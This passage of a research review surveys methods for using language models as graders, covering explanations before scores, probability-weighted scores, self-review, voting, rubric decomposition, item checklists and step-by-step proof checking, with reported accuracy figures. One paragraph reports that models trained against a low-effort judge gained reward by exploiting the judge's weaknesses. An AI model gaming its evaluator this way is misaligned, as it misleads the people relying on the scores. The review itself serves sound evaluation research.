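The best method also varies from problem to problem. *Mixture of Graders* tested 13 strategies on the same two benchmarks and again found comparative prompting the best on average, but in hindsight another strategy would have been better for 76% of problems. That figure overstates the possible gain from choosing a strategy for each problem, because one of 13 imperfect graders will often come closest by luck. Still, a small model trained to choose a strategy based on the problem and the reference reduced the mean squared error by up to 27.8% compared with the best single strategy.

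*RefGrader* argues for grading in more steps. It reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, grading in one step, reliably flagged incorrect solutions but was poor at deciding how much partial credit they deserved. It proposes a workflow that first derives a marking scheme from the reference solution and then grades in stages. This workflow adds both a marking scheme and extra steps, and Ma and colleagues found that a marking scheme helps a great deal even when the judge grades in a single step.

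### Reasoning and clear criteria

How much a judge gains from explaining itself may depend on what else is in the prompt. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4o score answers from 1 to 5 on a wide range of tasks, with and without a written explanation first. They also removed the scoring criteria, the reference answer or both. The table shows the correlation with human scores, using the average of five runs:

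| In the prompt | Score only | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference | 0.664 | 0.666 |
| Criteria only | 0.641 | 0.638 |
| Reference only | 0.570 | 0.591 |
| Neither | 0.422 | 0.487 |

The explanation made no difference when the prompt included criteria. When it didn't, the judge had to work out what mattered, and writing an explanation may have helped. But the explanation was a poor substitute for criteria and a reference, which together raised the correlation from 0.422 to 0.664 without any explanation. The criteria could be short, since describing only the lowest and highest scores worked about as well as describing all five.

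Averaging several scores also raised the correlation more than asking for an explanation did. When GPT-4o was given criteria and a reference and asked to explain its score, the correlation was 0.635 using only its most likely response and 0.666 using the average score from five varied responses. Yamauchi and colleagues therefore recommend averaging several scores without explanations, since a score alone takes only about one token.

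### Using the probabilities of different scores

Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible one. Usually only the most likely score counts, but one can also take the average, weighting each score $k$ by its probability $P(k)$:

$$\text{average score} = \sum_k k \, P(k)$$

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) illustrates this with two short stories. The judge's most likely score is 5 for both, a tie, but the averages of its score distributions are 3.84 and 3.31, so it favors the first. G-Eval had already used such averages. Wang and colleagues tested them in 120 comparisons across four models, and the average was more accurate than the most likely score in 92.

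The benefit was largest when the judge did not reason first. This table shows how often two of the judges preferred the right answer on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known preferences, when they scored each answer separately:

| Judge | Most likely score, explanation first | Most likely score, no explanation | Average score, explanation first | Average score, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
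| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |

Once a judge has written an argument, it tends to give nearly all the probability to the score that follows from that argument, which removes most of the uncertainty that averaging over the possible scores could have used. For GPT-4o, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

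Explanations don't always hurt. Wang and colleagues used a single explanation for each verdict, whereas Yamauchi and colleagues averaged over five and found no loss. Different explanations can lead to different scores, so averaging over several recovers some of the judge's uncertainty. Explanations also helped the smaller models when they had to pick the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. Llama 3.1 8B was right 68.9% of the time with an explanation and 58.9% without.

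### Models trained to reason

Most of the judges in these experiments were ordinary models that received an instruction to explain themselves. Training a model to reason can have a much larger effect. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared three small Qwen 3 models on RewardBench with their reasoning switched on and off. They also tried other aids with the reasoning off. The table gives the results for the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. Computation is relative to the plain prompt, and the last two columns are averages over the four categories:

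| Qwen 3 4B with | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 1.0× |
| Three runs combined | 96.1% | 61.7% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 80.0% | 3.0× |
| Seven graded examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 83.6% | 8.2× |
| Rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 84.0% | 1.3× |
| Reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 1.4× |
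| Reasoning switched on | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 89.7% | 1.8× |

Reasoning raised accuracy by more than 10 points while using less than twice the computation. Nearly all of the gain came from the difficult chat questions and the reasoning tasks. The model was already right on 95% of ordinary chat questions.

On safety, the rubric did better than reasoning. It described a proper refusal and penalized refusing harmless requests. A judge can't deduce such a policy by reasoning more, because the policy depends on what the people who wrote it decided.

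Reasoning doesn't fully make up for a very weak model either. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50% on hard chat and safety with or without reasoning, which is worse than guessing. On the reasoning tasks, however, its score rose from 51.5% to 70.3% when it reasoned first.

The larger model was also harder to distract when it reasoned. When the prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred one of the answers, its verdict stayed the same in 91.8% of cases with reasoning and 86.6% without. When the researchers made the worse answer longer, the figures were 83.5% and 73.9%. This seems to contradict Tapwal and colleagues, whose judges became easier to sway when told to consider several criteria. But those judges had no training in this kind of reasoning, and the prompt let them give the verdict first.

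Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with Qwen 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks. Reasoning helped most in math and coding. It had little effect on safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes made the verdicts on them worse. In the failures they read, the judge had expanded the question and brought in irrelevant considerations. Larger models also had less room to improve, because they were right more often without reasoning.

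### Having the judge review its verdict

A judge can also work in two passes, with the second building on the first. Ma and colleagues tried this on their set of 435 competition proofs. In the first pass, the judge decided whether the proof was correct and listed its main errors. In the second, it used that assessment to give a score from 0 to 7. Both the one-pass and the two-pass judge had a reference answer and a marking scheme:

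| Judge | MAE, one pass | MAE, two passes | Bias, one pass | Bias, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.964 | 1.065 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| o4-mini | 1.367 | 1.245 | +0.76 | +0.32 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.357 | 1.299 | +0.73 | +0.53 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that staged grading may help weaker models but not stronger ones. As with their strict instructions, a simpler explanation is that the second prompt made every judge harsher. A judge that has just listed a proof's errors will probably give it fewer points. Lower scores help o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which were too generous, but o3 had almost no bias to correct.

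The rankings only partly fit this explanation. The two passes made o3 and DeepSeek-R1 worse at ranking the three proofs of the same problem, which suggests these models did not get better at telling good proofs from bad ones. But o4-mini's ranking improved slightly (from 0.476 to 0.503), so it may have gained something beyond a stricter standard.

In another design, the judge graded a proof, criticized its own grading and then gave a final score. For o3, the MAE was 1.107 at first, 1.055 after the criticism and 1.058 at the end. For o4-mini, it rose from 1.400 to 1.433 and ended at 1.424. These changes are too small to distinguish from chance. For both models, the final scores were less accurate than those from the ordinary single pass.

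Self-review probably does so little because the reviewer has the same abilities and information as the judge. The reviewer can catch a slip, such as a miscounted total, but if the judge accepted a false lemma because it couldn't identify why the lemma fails, the reviewer will most likely accept it too. The reviewer also starts from a written justification for one score.

### Why repetition removes only random error

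Running the judge several times from scratch avoids that last problem, because no run sees the others' verdicts. Ma and colleagues ran o3 five times on every proof. Single runs had an average MAE of 0.981, while the median of the five scores had an MAE of 0.926 and was more often within one point of the experts' scores (77.7% of cases, compared with 75.5%). ProofGrader uses this median method, which beat both staged designs.

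The gain is modest for a reason that a little algebra makes clear. Suppose that on each answer the judge has a persistent error $b$, which is the same in every run, and a random error with variance $\sigma^2$. If one averages $n$ independent runs, the expected squared error on that answer is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Averaging more runs shrinks only the second term. For o3, the root mean squared error was 1.265 in a single run and 1.169 for the average of five. Squaring these and solving for the two terms gives a $\sigma^2$ of about 0.29 and an average $b^2$ of about 1.31. Over 80% of o3's single-run squared error would therefore remain after any number of runs, and the root mean squared error would never fall below about 1.14. This estimate is rough because the published figures are averages over problems. Some of the remaining error also comes from mistakes in the experts' grades.

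Voting on verdicts works the same way. If a judge accepts a wrong answer in 30% of runs, a majority of five will accept it only 16% of the time. If it accepts the answer in 70% of runs, the majority will accept it 84% of the time. Voting makes the judge's more common verdict even more likely, whether or not it is right. Ospanov and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro overrated their proofs by 1.35 points in a single run and by 1.38 with a majority vote of 16. They had set the model to vary its wording very little, so voting also had less random error to cancel.

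Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tested newer models on IMO-GradingBench, where a proof passes if it earns at least 6 of 7 points. The judges received a reference solution but no marking scheme. Their biases hardly changed between runs. In three repeat runs on the same proofs, Gemma 4 31B was 0.34 to 0.46 points too generous on average, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 0.72 to 0.87 points too harsh. Grayzel also combined each model's three repeat runs by majority vote and by a unanimous rule, under which a proof passes only if it passes every time. The table shows agreement with the human pass-or-fail decisions on about 200 proofs:

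| Judge | Average of three runs | Majority vote | Unanimous rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.8% | 90.1% | 89.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.2% | 84.7% | 88.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.5% | 82.4% | 84.9% |

The majority vote added about a point or less. The unanimous rule helped GPT-OSS and Gemma more, because they passed too many weak proofs and the rule is stricter. It works partly by raising the standard for passing a proof, which repeated judging alone does not do.

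A panel of different models has an advantage over one model that votes with itself, because different models are less likely to make the same errors. Grayzel combined all three judges on 1,000 proofs. With a majority vote, the panel agreed with the humans on 86.3% of them, slightly less than DeepSeek alone (87.3%). With the unanimous rule, agreement was 87.9%, too small a difference from DeepSeek to count as an improvement. The choice of rule had a larger effect on which kind of error the panel made. The majority vote accepted about 107 proofs that the humans had rejected and rejected about 30 that they had accepted, while the unanimous rule made 45 errors of the first kind and 76 of the second. The unanimous rule therefore suits someone who mainly wants to avoid accepting false proofs, and the majority vote suits someone more worried about rejecting good ones.

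### Making the judge argue for every grade

A judge that reviews its verdict tends to confirm it, so one remedy is to make it consider other verdicts as seriously as its own. Ospanov and colleagues built MABGrader to do this. The model first writes a justification for each of the eight grades from 0 to 7, then rates the fairness of one justification at a time. After each rating, a program picks the next justification to check, favoring those with high ratings and those with few ratings. The program uses a standard formula for the "multi-armed bandit" problem (hence the system's name), which is how to divide attempts among options of unknown value.

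The researchers compared 16 rounds of this procedure with a majority vote of 16 ordinary runs, on their 48 proofs with planted errors. In both cases the judge had the reference answer and marking scheme:

| Judge | QWK, vote | QWK, MABGrader | Bias, vote | Bias, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | 0.66 | −0.62 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.45 | 0.63 | +1.38 | +0.34 |
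| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | 0.57 | +1.81 | −0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.35 | +2.15 | +0.20 |

For the three judges that had been too generous, the procedure removed much of the bias that remained after voting. A judge that has to defend a grade of 1 must look for serious errors, which it might not otherwise do when a proof resembles the reference. But Kimi's scores, though no longer too high on average, still agreed poorly with the experts' scores, and Qwen became too harsh. The test set is also small, at 48 proofs, and the researchers chose one of the procedure's settings after trying several. If they tried them on those same proofs, the results somewhat overstate how well the procedure works.

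### When reasoning is worth its cost

Asking the judge to reason first is worth the extra computation when it can't verify an answer at a glance, as with a proof, a program or a calculation. It is usually a waste when the verdict is obvious or depends on a policy or fact that the prompt should supply.

Even for proofs, more reasoning does not always help. Grayzel ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 proofs at its default setting (about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof) and its high setting (about 10,400). The model agreed with the humans on 84.0% of the proofs at both settings, but the cost rose from $7.07 to $28.61. For GPT-OSS-120B, on a different sample, agreement rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest. The model was hardly useful at minimal effort, because failing every proof in that sample would have given about 68% agreement.

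The choice of model affected the price much more than the accuracy. Grading 200 proofs cost $0.32 with GPT-OSS at its highest setting and $32.45 with Claude Opus 4.7, yet Grayzel found GPT-OSS no worse at deciding whether a proof should pass. These judges had a reference solution, which probably reduced the need for a stronger model.

*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) reports something similar for judges that check how AI agents carry out tasks on a computer. A smaller model with more reasoning often did better than a larger one with less, at a lower cost. More reasoning usually improved the verdicts, but a little reasoning was sometimes worse than none, perhaps because the model had to stop before it finished reasoning. With maximum reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol identified which subgoal an agent was pursuing almost as well as humans did (97.0% against 98.4%). It was much worse than humans at judging whether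 a subgoal was feasible (61.9% against 91.6%). On that question, more reasoning generally lowered the scores, apparently because it led the models to judge too many subgoals feasible.

Limiting a judge's reasoning can be riskier when its scores are used to train another model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained versions of Qwen3 8B to judge with different amounts of reasoning, then used them to reward other models. Models trained with the low-effort judge reached high rewards sooner, but more by exploiting the judge's weaknesses than by giving better answers. The judge that reasoned the most produced the best models.

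For everyday judging, one can also decide case by case whether to have the judge reason. Zhang and colleagues trained a small program, or router, to predict from a question and its two answers whether reasoning is likely to improve the verdict. The router turns reasoning on only in those cases and keeps the total cost within a budget. Because it learns from past questions, it can exceed the budget or misjudge when new ones are different. To guard against this, the researchers gave extra weight in training to the cases with the most errors and the highest costs, and found that the router then performed better on unfamiliar questions.

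## Splitting one evaluation into many smaller judgments

A judge that reasons first or reviews its own verdict still has to evaluate a whole answer at once. The alternative is to ask it several narrower questions and combine the results with a program. One can split the rubric and have the judge score each criterion separately, or split the answer and have it check each step or claim separately. In recent tests, splitting the rubric has rarely made scores more accurate, and it did the most harm when a model rewrote the rubric in the process. Splitting the answer can expose errors that a judge would otherwise miss, but each extra check adds to the risk of a false alarm.

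### How criteria decomposition works

To give an overall score, a judge must combine many considerations into one number. Malaquias Jr. et al. (2026), in *Prosa*, argue that this hides the reasoning behind the score and that only a strong judge can do it reliably. Scoring each criterion separately may also reduce the halo effect, in which one strong quality, such as fluent writing, raises the scores for other criteria.

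Criteria decomposition works in three steps:

1. A person or a model divides the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, each with its own scale.
2. The judge scores the answer on each subcriterion.
3. A program multiplies each score $s_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results:

$$\text{total score} = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_k s_k$$

The most direct test is *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, April 2026), from the American research nonprofit RAND. The researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini divide the rubrics into parts. They needed graded answers to weight the parts, but expert grades are scarce, so they used synthetic ones. GPT-4.1 wrote answers meant to deserve a particular score, o4-mini graded them, and the researchers kept the answers whose grade matched the intended score. They then used an optimization program to find the weights that minimized error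 on 85 of these answers.

For student essays, scored from 1 to 6, the published result has four subcriteria. The last two columns show how it would score an invented essay:

| Subcriterion | Weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical thinking and point of view | 0.28 | 5 | 1.41 |
| Use of evidence | 0.15 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Structure and coherence | 0.49 | 4 | 1.95 |
| Language and mechanics | 0.08 | 4 | 0.33 |
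| Total | 1.00 | | 3.99 |

### The RAND comparison

Dev and colleagues tested five methods with five models on four sets of expert-graded answers. One set contains 235 essays by school students. HarmBench contains chatbots' responses to harmful requests, scored from 0 (refused) to 3 (fully complied). BioTAQ contains 48 answers to specialized biology questions, and TwistDNA contains 70 transcripts of AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software.

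The researchers used criteria decomposition on the essays and HarmBench, and compared it with a single prompt that contained the original rubric. The table shows the normalized MAE, so lower is better:

| Judge | Essays, single prompt | Essays, decomposed | HarmBench, single prompt | HarmBench, decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.098 | 0.235 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 | 0.142 | 0.114 | 0.218 |
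| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.105 | 0.196 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.167 | 0.146 | 0.251 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.133 | 0.387 |

The single prompt was more accurate in all ten comparisons. On essays, the difference for GPT-4.1 is negligible, but for GPT-4o the 95% intervals don't overlap. On HarmBench, splitting the evaluation multiplied the error by about two or more.

The study's headline figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points with the single prompt, compares these judges with weaker models, GPT-4.1 nano and the older Prometheus, which also used a single prompt. The gain therefore comes from the stronger models and is not evidence for simpler prompts. The evidence for simpler prompts is in the table above, which compares each model with itself under different prompts.

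### Why the decomposed rubrics did worse

Dividing the essay rubric changed its meaning. The original calls for "examples, reasons, and other evidence", but the new subcriterion on evidence calls for evidence from source texts. RAND told its human graders that these essays need no source text. A student who argues well from personal experience could therefore get a 2 for evidence instead of a 5. The invented essay above is an example, and with a 5 for evidence its total would have been 4.43. People reviewed the new criteria as part of the method and found nothing to correct.

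The weights are also doubtful because they reflect what GPT-4.1 and o4-mini associate with each score, which may differ from what experts reward in real students' work. With decomposed rubrics of about this size, GPT-4.1 mini had an error of about 0.09 on the synthetic essays but 0.142 on the real ones. Dev and colleagues conclude that the method overfitted to peculiarities of the synthetic data.

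On HarmBench, the weighted sum is probably part of the problem. Three people each decided whether the chatbot had complied, and the researchers added up their votes, so the human score is 0 or 3 whenever all three agreed. An average of nine subscores is seldom at either end of the scale. The rubric also contains conditions that override everything else, such as the rule that harmful text doesn't count if it isn't what the user requested. In a weighted sum, a response that fails this condition can still get most of the points for the other subcriteria. A separate rule that sets the total to zero when the condition fails would avoid this.

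The study's results may also not hold for the strongest current judges, because the researchers left out reasoning models due to their cost and harder-to-reproduce verdicts. As in the circuit-analysis study, the researchers changed the wording, weights and format together, so it is impossible to tell how much harm each change caused.

### Letting a model rewrite the prompt

Dev and colleagues also tried two ways of improving the single prompt automatically. In one, metaprompting, a model rewrites the rubric to include an expert persona, explicit decision rules and examples. This made little difference on the essays, except for GPT-4o mini, whose error rose from 0.129 to 0.152. On HarmBench, it raised every model's error to at least 0.436.

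The other method used DSPy, a software framework that tries many versions of the instructions and examples and keeps the one with the smallest error on a set of graded answers. In this case the answers were again synthetic. On the essays, DSPy raised GPT-4o's error from 0.119 to 0.333, though Claude 3.5 Haiku's hardly changed. On HarmBench, it raised GPT-4.1's error from 0.098 to 0.469, while GPT-4.1 mini's stayed almost the same (0.114 and 0.116).

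The researchers blame overfitting here too, but a simpler fault is that the optimized essay prompt they published asks for a score from 1 to 4, while the essays are graded from 1 to 6. On TwistDNA, four of the five models had the same error with DSPy, 0.188, which suggests they all gave the same scores. A person who read the prompt and a few dozen of its scores would probably have noticed both problems.

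### Asking separately without changing the rubric

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) isolates the effect of asking about each criterion separately. It tested three judges that can reason before answering: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each judge either read the whole rubric and returned a verdict on every criterion, or received the same criteria one at a time. The test covered about 5,000 verdicts on essays, chatbot replies, dialogues and chemistry answers.

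The nine sets of answers and three judges give 27 comparisons. In 16, the accuracy of the two methods was almost certainly within five percentage points, and seven were inconclusive. The whole rubric was better in two, both on essays by learners of English. Luna's exact match there was 20.0% with the whole rubric and 14.1% with separate questions, and Gemini's was 35.9% and 29.8%. Separate questions were better in the other two, by 5.3 points for Luna on long answers to everyday questions and by 4.5 points for Gemini on ratings of assistants' replies.

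The essay results may reflect a change in how harshly the models graded. Luna placed the essays 1.28 levels too low on average with separate questions and 1.05 levels too low with the whole rubric. Gemini was also less harsh with the whole rubric, but DeepSeek was slightly harsher and its results did not improve.

Asking separately changed many individual verdicts. Luna gave a different verdict in 24% of cases, whereas repeating the whole-rubric prompt changed about 14%. But the changes made verdicts worse about as often as they made them better. Splitting therefore seems roughly neutral for these judges, which makes it more likely that RAND's large losses came from the rewritten criteria and the weighting.

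Separate questions required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only about 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini, because the judge has to write out its reasoning on every criterion either way.

### Lists of yes-or-no items

Criteria such as "structure and coherence" still leave the judge to decide what counts as a 4. An item list avoids this because the judge only decides, yes or no, whether the answer contains each item. The program then adds up the points.

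RAND tested this on the two biology sets, whose experts had already graded by such lists or by a scale of task success. The table again shows normalized MAE:

| Judge | BioTAQ, single prompt | BioTAQ, separate items | TwistDNA, single prompt | TwistDNA, separate items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.038 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.045 | 0.076 |
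| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.105 | 0.131 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.081 |

On BioTAQ, judging each item separately helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble tracking up to 22 items in one prompt. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku's gain is large, and with 48 answers the other differences could easily be due to chance. On TwistDNA, judging each item separately made all five models less accurate.

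The best-known use of item lists is HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI released in 2025. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped create it, and that physicians wrote the rubrics for its 5,000 conversations. Each rubric item is worth positive or negative points. The score is the sum of the points for all items that apply, divided by the highest possible sum. Suppose three good features are worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and a dangerous recommendation is worth −3. A reply that has the first and third features but also makes the dangerous recommendation scores (5 + 2 − 3) / 10, or 40%.

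*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, tested how well judges apply these items on 52 of the original English cases. It used a version of the F1 score that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts, where 1 is perfect agreement and guessing scores about 0.5. The judges scored 0.667 to 0.674 against the physicians, who scored 0.728 against each other. The judges were thus closer to the physicians' level of agreement than to guessing, but that level is modest. On 911 items of the Japanese version, two physicians gave the same verdict 75.6% of the time, a kappa of 0.51, and their total scores for a case differed by 0.235 on average.

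Results also vary with the judge model. Rao and Callison-Burch found that, on 406 HealthBench verdicts, Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed with the physicians' majority 79.6% of the time, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 76.4% and GPT-5.6 Luna 70.4%.

Graders therefore still need judgment when they work from a list of items. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which tests Chinese medical models, reports that physicians often disagree about replies that are broadly plausible but leave something implicit, such as when a patient should seek emergency care. If an item requires that the reply "explains when to go to the hospital", a grader still has to decide whether "if it gets worse" is enough.

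*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) recommends that each rubric item test one thing and contain everything needed to check it. For example, a judge must know Canada's capital to check "mentions the capital of Canada", but can check "mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa" by comparing it with the answer. A list of such items works like a reference answer divided into parts. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well AI systems understand office files, uses its items this way. Experts check every item against the file in advance, so the judges need only the question, the item and the system's answer.

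Splitting an evaluation into items mainly takes experts' time, and models can save some of it by writing the items. In *Thomson* (2026), a model extracted items from reference answers, and people had to correct 11.95% of the items. If such mistakes were spread at random, about 72% of ten-item lists would contain at least one.

Even if a split rubric doesn't improve the total score, it can show where a judge is unreliable, which a single overall score would hide. In a test described in *Autorubric* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash matched the correct label 87% of the time for factual accuracy, but only 38–58% of the time on criteria with graded scales. Some of that gap is inevitable because a scale offers more ways to be slightly wrong, and the judge came within one level of the correct label in 85–93% of cases. It also recognized 70% of answers that were too brief but only 14% of those that were too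 wordy.

### Why averaging many scores helps less than expected

Splitting a rubric should at least let the random errors in the separate scores cancel out. How much they cancel depends on how strongly the errors are correlated.

Suppose a judge gives $k$ scores with equal weight. The error in each has variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two scores have correlation $r$. The variance of their sum consists of $k$ terms of $s^2$, one for each score, and $k(k-1)$ terms of $rs^2$, one for each ordered pair of scores. Dividing by $k^2$ gives the variance of the average:

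$$\frac{ks^2 + k(k-1)rs^2}{k^2} = \frac{s^2\,[1+(k-1)r]}{k}$$

Averaging six independent scores would leave 17% of the original variance. With a correlation of 0.5, 3.5/6, or 58%, remains, and the typical error shrinks by only about a quarter. Six such scores reduce the noise about as much as 1.7 independent ones would. Adding more criteria cannot reduce the variance below $rs^2$, which here is half of the original.

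Errors on different criteria are likely to be correlated because the same model reads the same answer each time. If the model misunderstands an essay's central argument, its scores for reasoning, evidence and organization may all be wrong in the same direction. As with repeated runs, averaging the scores does not correct a judge that is too generous on every criterion.

Unequal weights reduce the benefit further. With RAND's four essay weights, 35% of the variance would remain even if the errors were fully independent, compared with 25% for four equal weights. The difference arises because one score accounts for almost half of RAND's total.

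Using different models for the separate scores might lower the correlation, but perhaps not by much. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing any text. In the cases where Jev was most confident in a wrong verdict, the three language models had made the same mistake 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. The human labels may be debatable in some of these cases. The median verdict of several judges was never clearly more accurate than the verdict of the best one alone.

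### Checking a solution step by step

When the judge splits an answer instead of the rubric, averaging is usually the wrong way to combine the results. A proof with nine valid steps and one invalid one isn't 90% correct. The usual procedure is stricter:

1. Divide the solution into steps.
2. Show the judge the problem and the solution up to step $i$, and ask whether step $i$ is correct.
3. Accept the solution only if every step passes. Otherwise, report the first rejected step as the location of the error.

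*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test on 2,186 solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to simple tasks such as sorting words alphabetically. Judges had to find the first wrong step, such as one where PaLM 2 dropped a word from its list, or say that there was none. GPT-4 was right on 39.8% of the solutions when it read each one as a whole, 52.9% when it answered yes or no for every step, and 43.4% when it also wrote out its reasoning for every step.

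Most of the solutions behind these totals contained an error, so a judge that raised more objections could do better overall. But on the solutions without errors, accuracy fell considerably when the models checked each step, and it was lowest when they also reasoned about each one. Tyen and colleagues suggest that every additional output gives the judge another chance to find a mistake that isn't there.

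False alarms compound over the steps of a solution, just as errors do over the separate aspects of an answer. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, and these mistakes are independent, about 60% of flawless ten-step solutions pass (0.95¹⁰) and about 36% of twenty-step ones. To pass 95% of flawless ten-step solutions, the judge would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per step.

Rejecting a solution for any failed step also lets fewer wrong solutions pass. Suppose one of the ten steps is wrong and the judge misses such errors 30% of the time. The solution passes only if the judge misses the error and also accepts the nine correct steps, which happens 19% of the time (0.30 × 0.95⁹). But much of the improvement is accidental, because the judge rejects some of these solutions for a step that was correct. A student given this feedback would look for the mistake in the wrong place.

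Checking each step three times and taking the majority vote would cut the false-alarm rate per step from 5% to 0.7%, so 93% of flawless ten-step solutions would pass. These figures hold only if the judge's errors are independent from run to run.

### What newer judges find

Current models do much better on easy solutions. ProcessBench, a standard test, contains 3,400 solutions to math problems from elementary to olympiad level, and the task is again to find the first wrong step or conclude that there is none. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reports results for Claude Opus 5.5 on 200 solutions from the two easier parts. The model correctly found no error in 97 of the 100 flawless solutions. In the other 100, it identified the first wrong step exactly 85 times and came within one step of it 94 times. If a flawless solution has six steps,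 a 97% chance of passing it means the model wrongly flags each step about 0.5% of the time.

Harder proofs reveal a different weakness. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had experts label 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to olympiad-level problems, which took more than 500 hours. The solutions came from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The experts counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked sufficient support or depended on an earlier mistake. The table shows the balanced accuracy of five of the 29 judges, which averages their accuracy on correct and incorrect cases:

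| Judge | Each step | Whole solution | First wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 89.7% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 85.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.1% | 83.9% | 64.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 78.2% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2% | 58.9% | 52.4% |

The weaker judges accepted nearly every step. The published averages imply that GPT-4.1 accepted 98% of the correct steps but 86% of the wrong ones. Splitting a proof into steps does little to help a judge that can't tell whether a step is valid. GPT-5 was better at deciding whether a solution contained any error than at finding the first one, which makes sense because a judge can reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason.

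These results also show that GPT-5's false alarms aren't independent. It accepted at most 94% of correct steps, so if its errors had been independent, it would have passed at most 59% of flawless nine-step solutions. It passed at least 86% of the flawless solutions, so its false alarms must cluster, probably in solutions that also contain real errors. Assuming independence therefore underestimates how many flawless solutions this judge passes, though the estimate may be closer for a judge that checks every step in a separate call.

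A judge can correctly reject a solution but blame the wrong step. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note that a mistake may look plausible until its consequences appear later. Suppose a student reads a 20% discount as a 20% surcharge and multiplies the price by 1.2. The multiplication is correct, and the judge may object only when the sale price turns out higher than the original. To find the source of an error, the researchers have the judge check whether each step follows from the earlier ones and whether it can support the next. Where the two checks disagree, the judge divides that part of the solution into smaller steps and checks again.

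Some checks don't need a language model's judgment. In *EngTrace* (2025), a test of engineering problems, an expert reviewed a judge's objections to steps in correct answers and found only 7 of 15 justified. The expert also reviewed objections from a separate arithmetic check and found 171 of 189 justified. It may therefore be best to leave the calculations to such a check and ask the judge only about the remaining steps.

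### Splitting an answer into claims

A factual answer can be split into claims even when it has no steps. In FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, a model divides a long text into short factual claims and checks each one against a source. The score is the share of claims that the source supports. Later systems such as SAFE add a web search for each claim.

Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors before any checking starts. "The drug reduced deaths in men but not in women" might become "The drug reduced deaths", which is misleading. Counting every claim equally can also distort the result, because an answer with nine trivial truths and one dangerous falsehood scores 90%.

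The biggest weakness is that a list of an answer's claims contains nothing the answer left out. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, measured how much this matters. The judges received a question, a reference answer and another answer, and had to decide whether the reference supported the answer fully, partly or not at all. An answer that omitted part of the reference counted as partly supported. Zhang compared four prompts, each for a single call:

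- List the claims in the answer and check each against the reference.
- Judge the answer as a whole with a rubric that covers correctness and completeness.
- List the claims in the reference and check whether the answer covers each one.
- Do both kinds of splitting.

The table shows accuracy on two datasets. The hard part is noticing that half of the reference is missing in ASQA, and rejecting common misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

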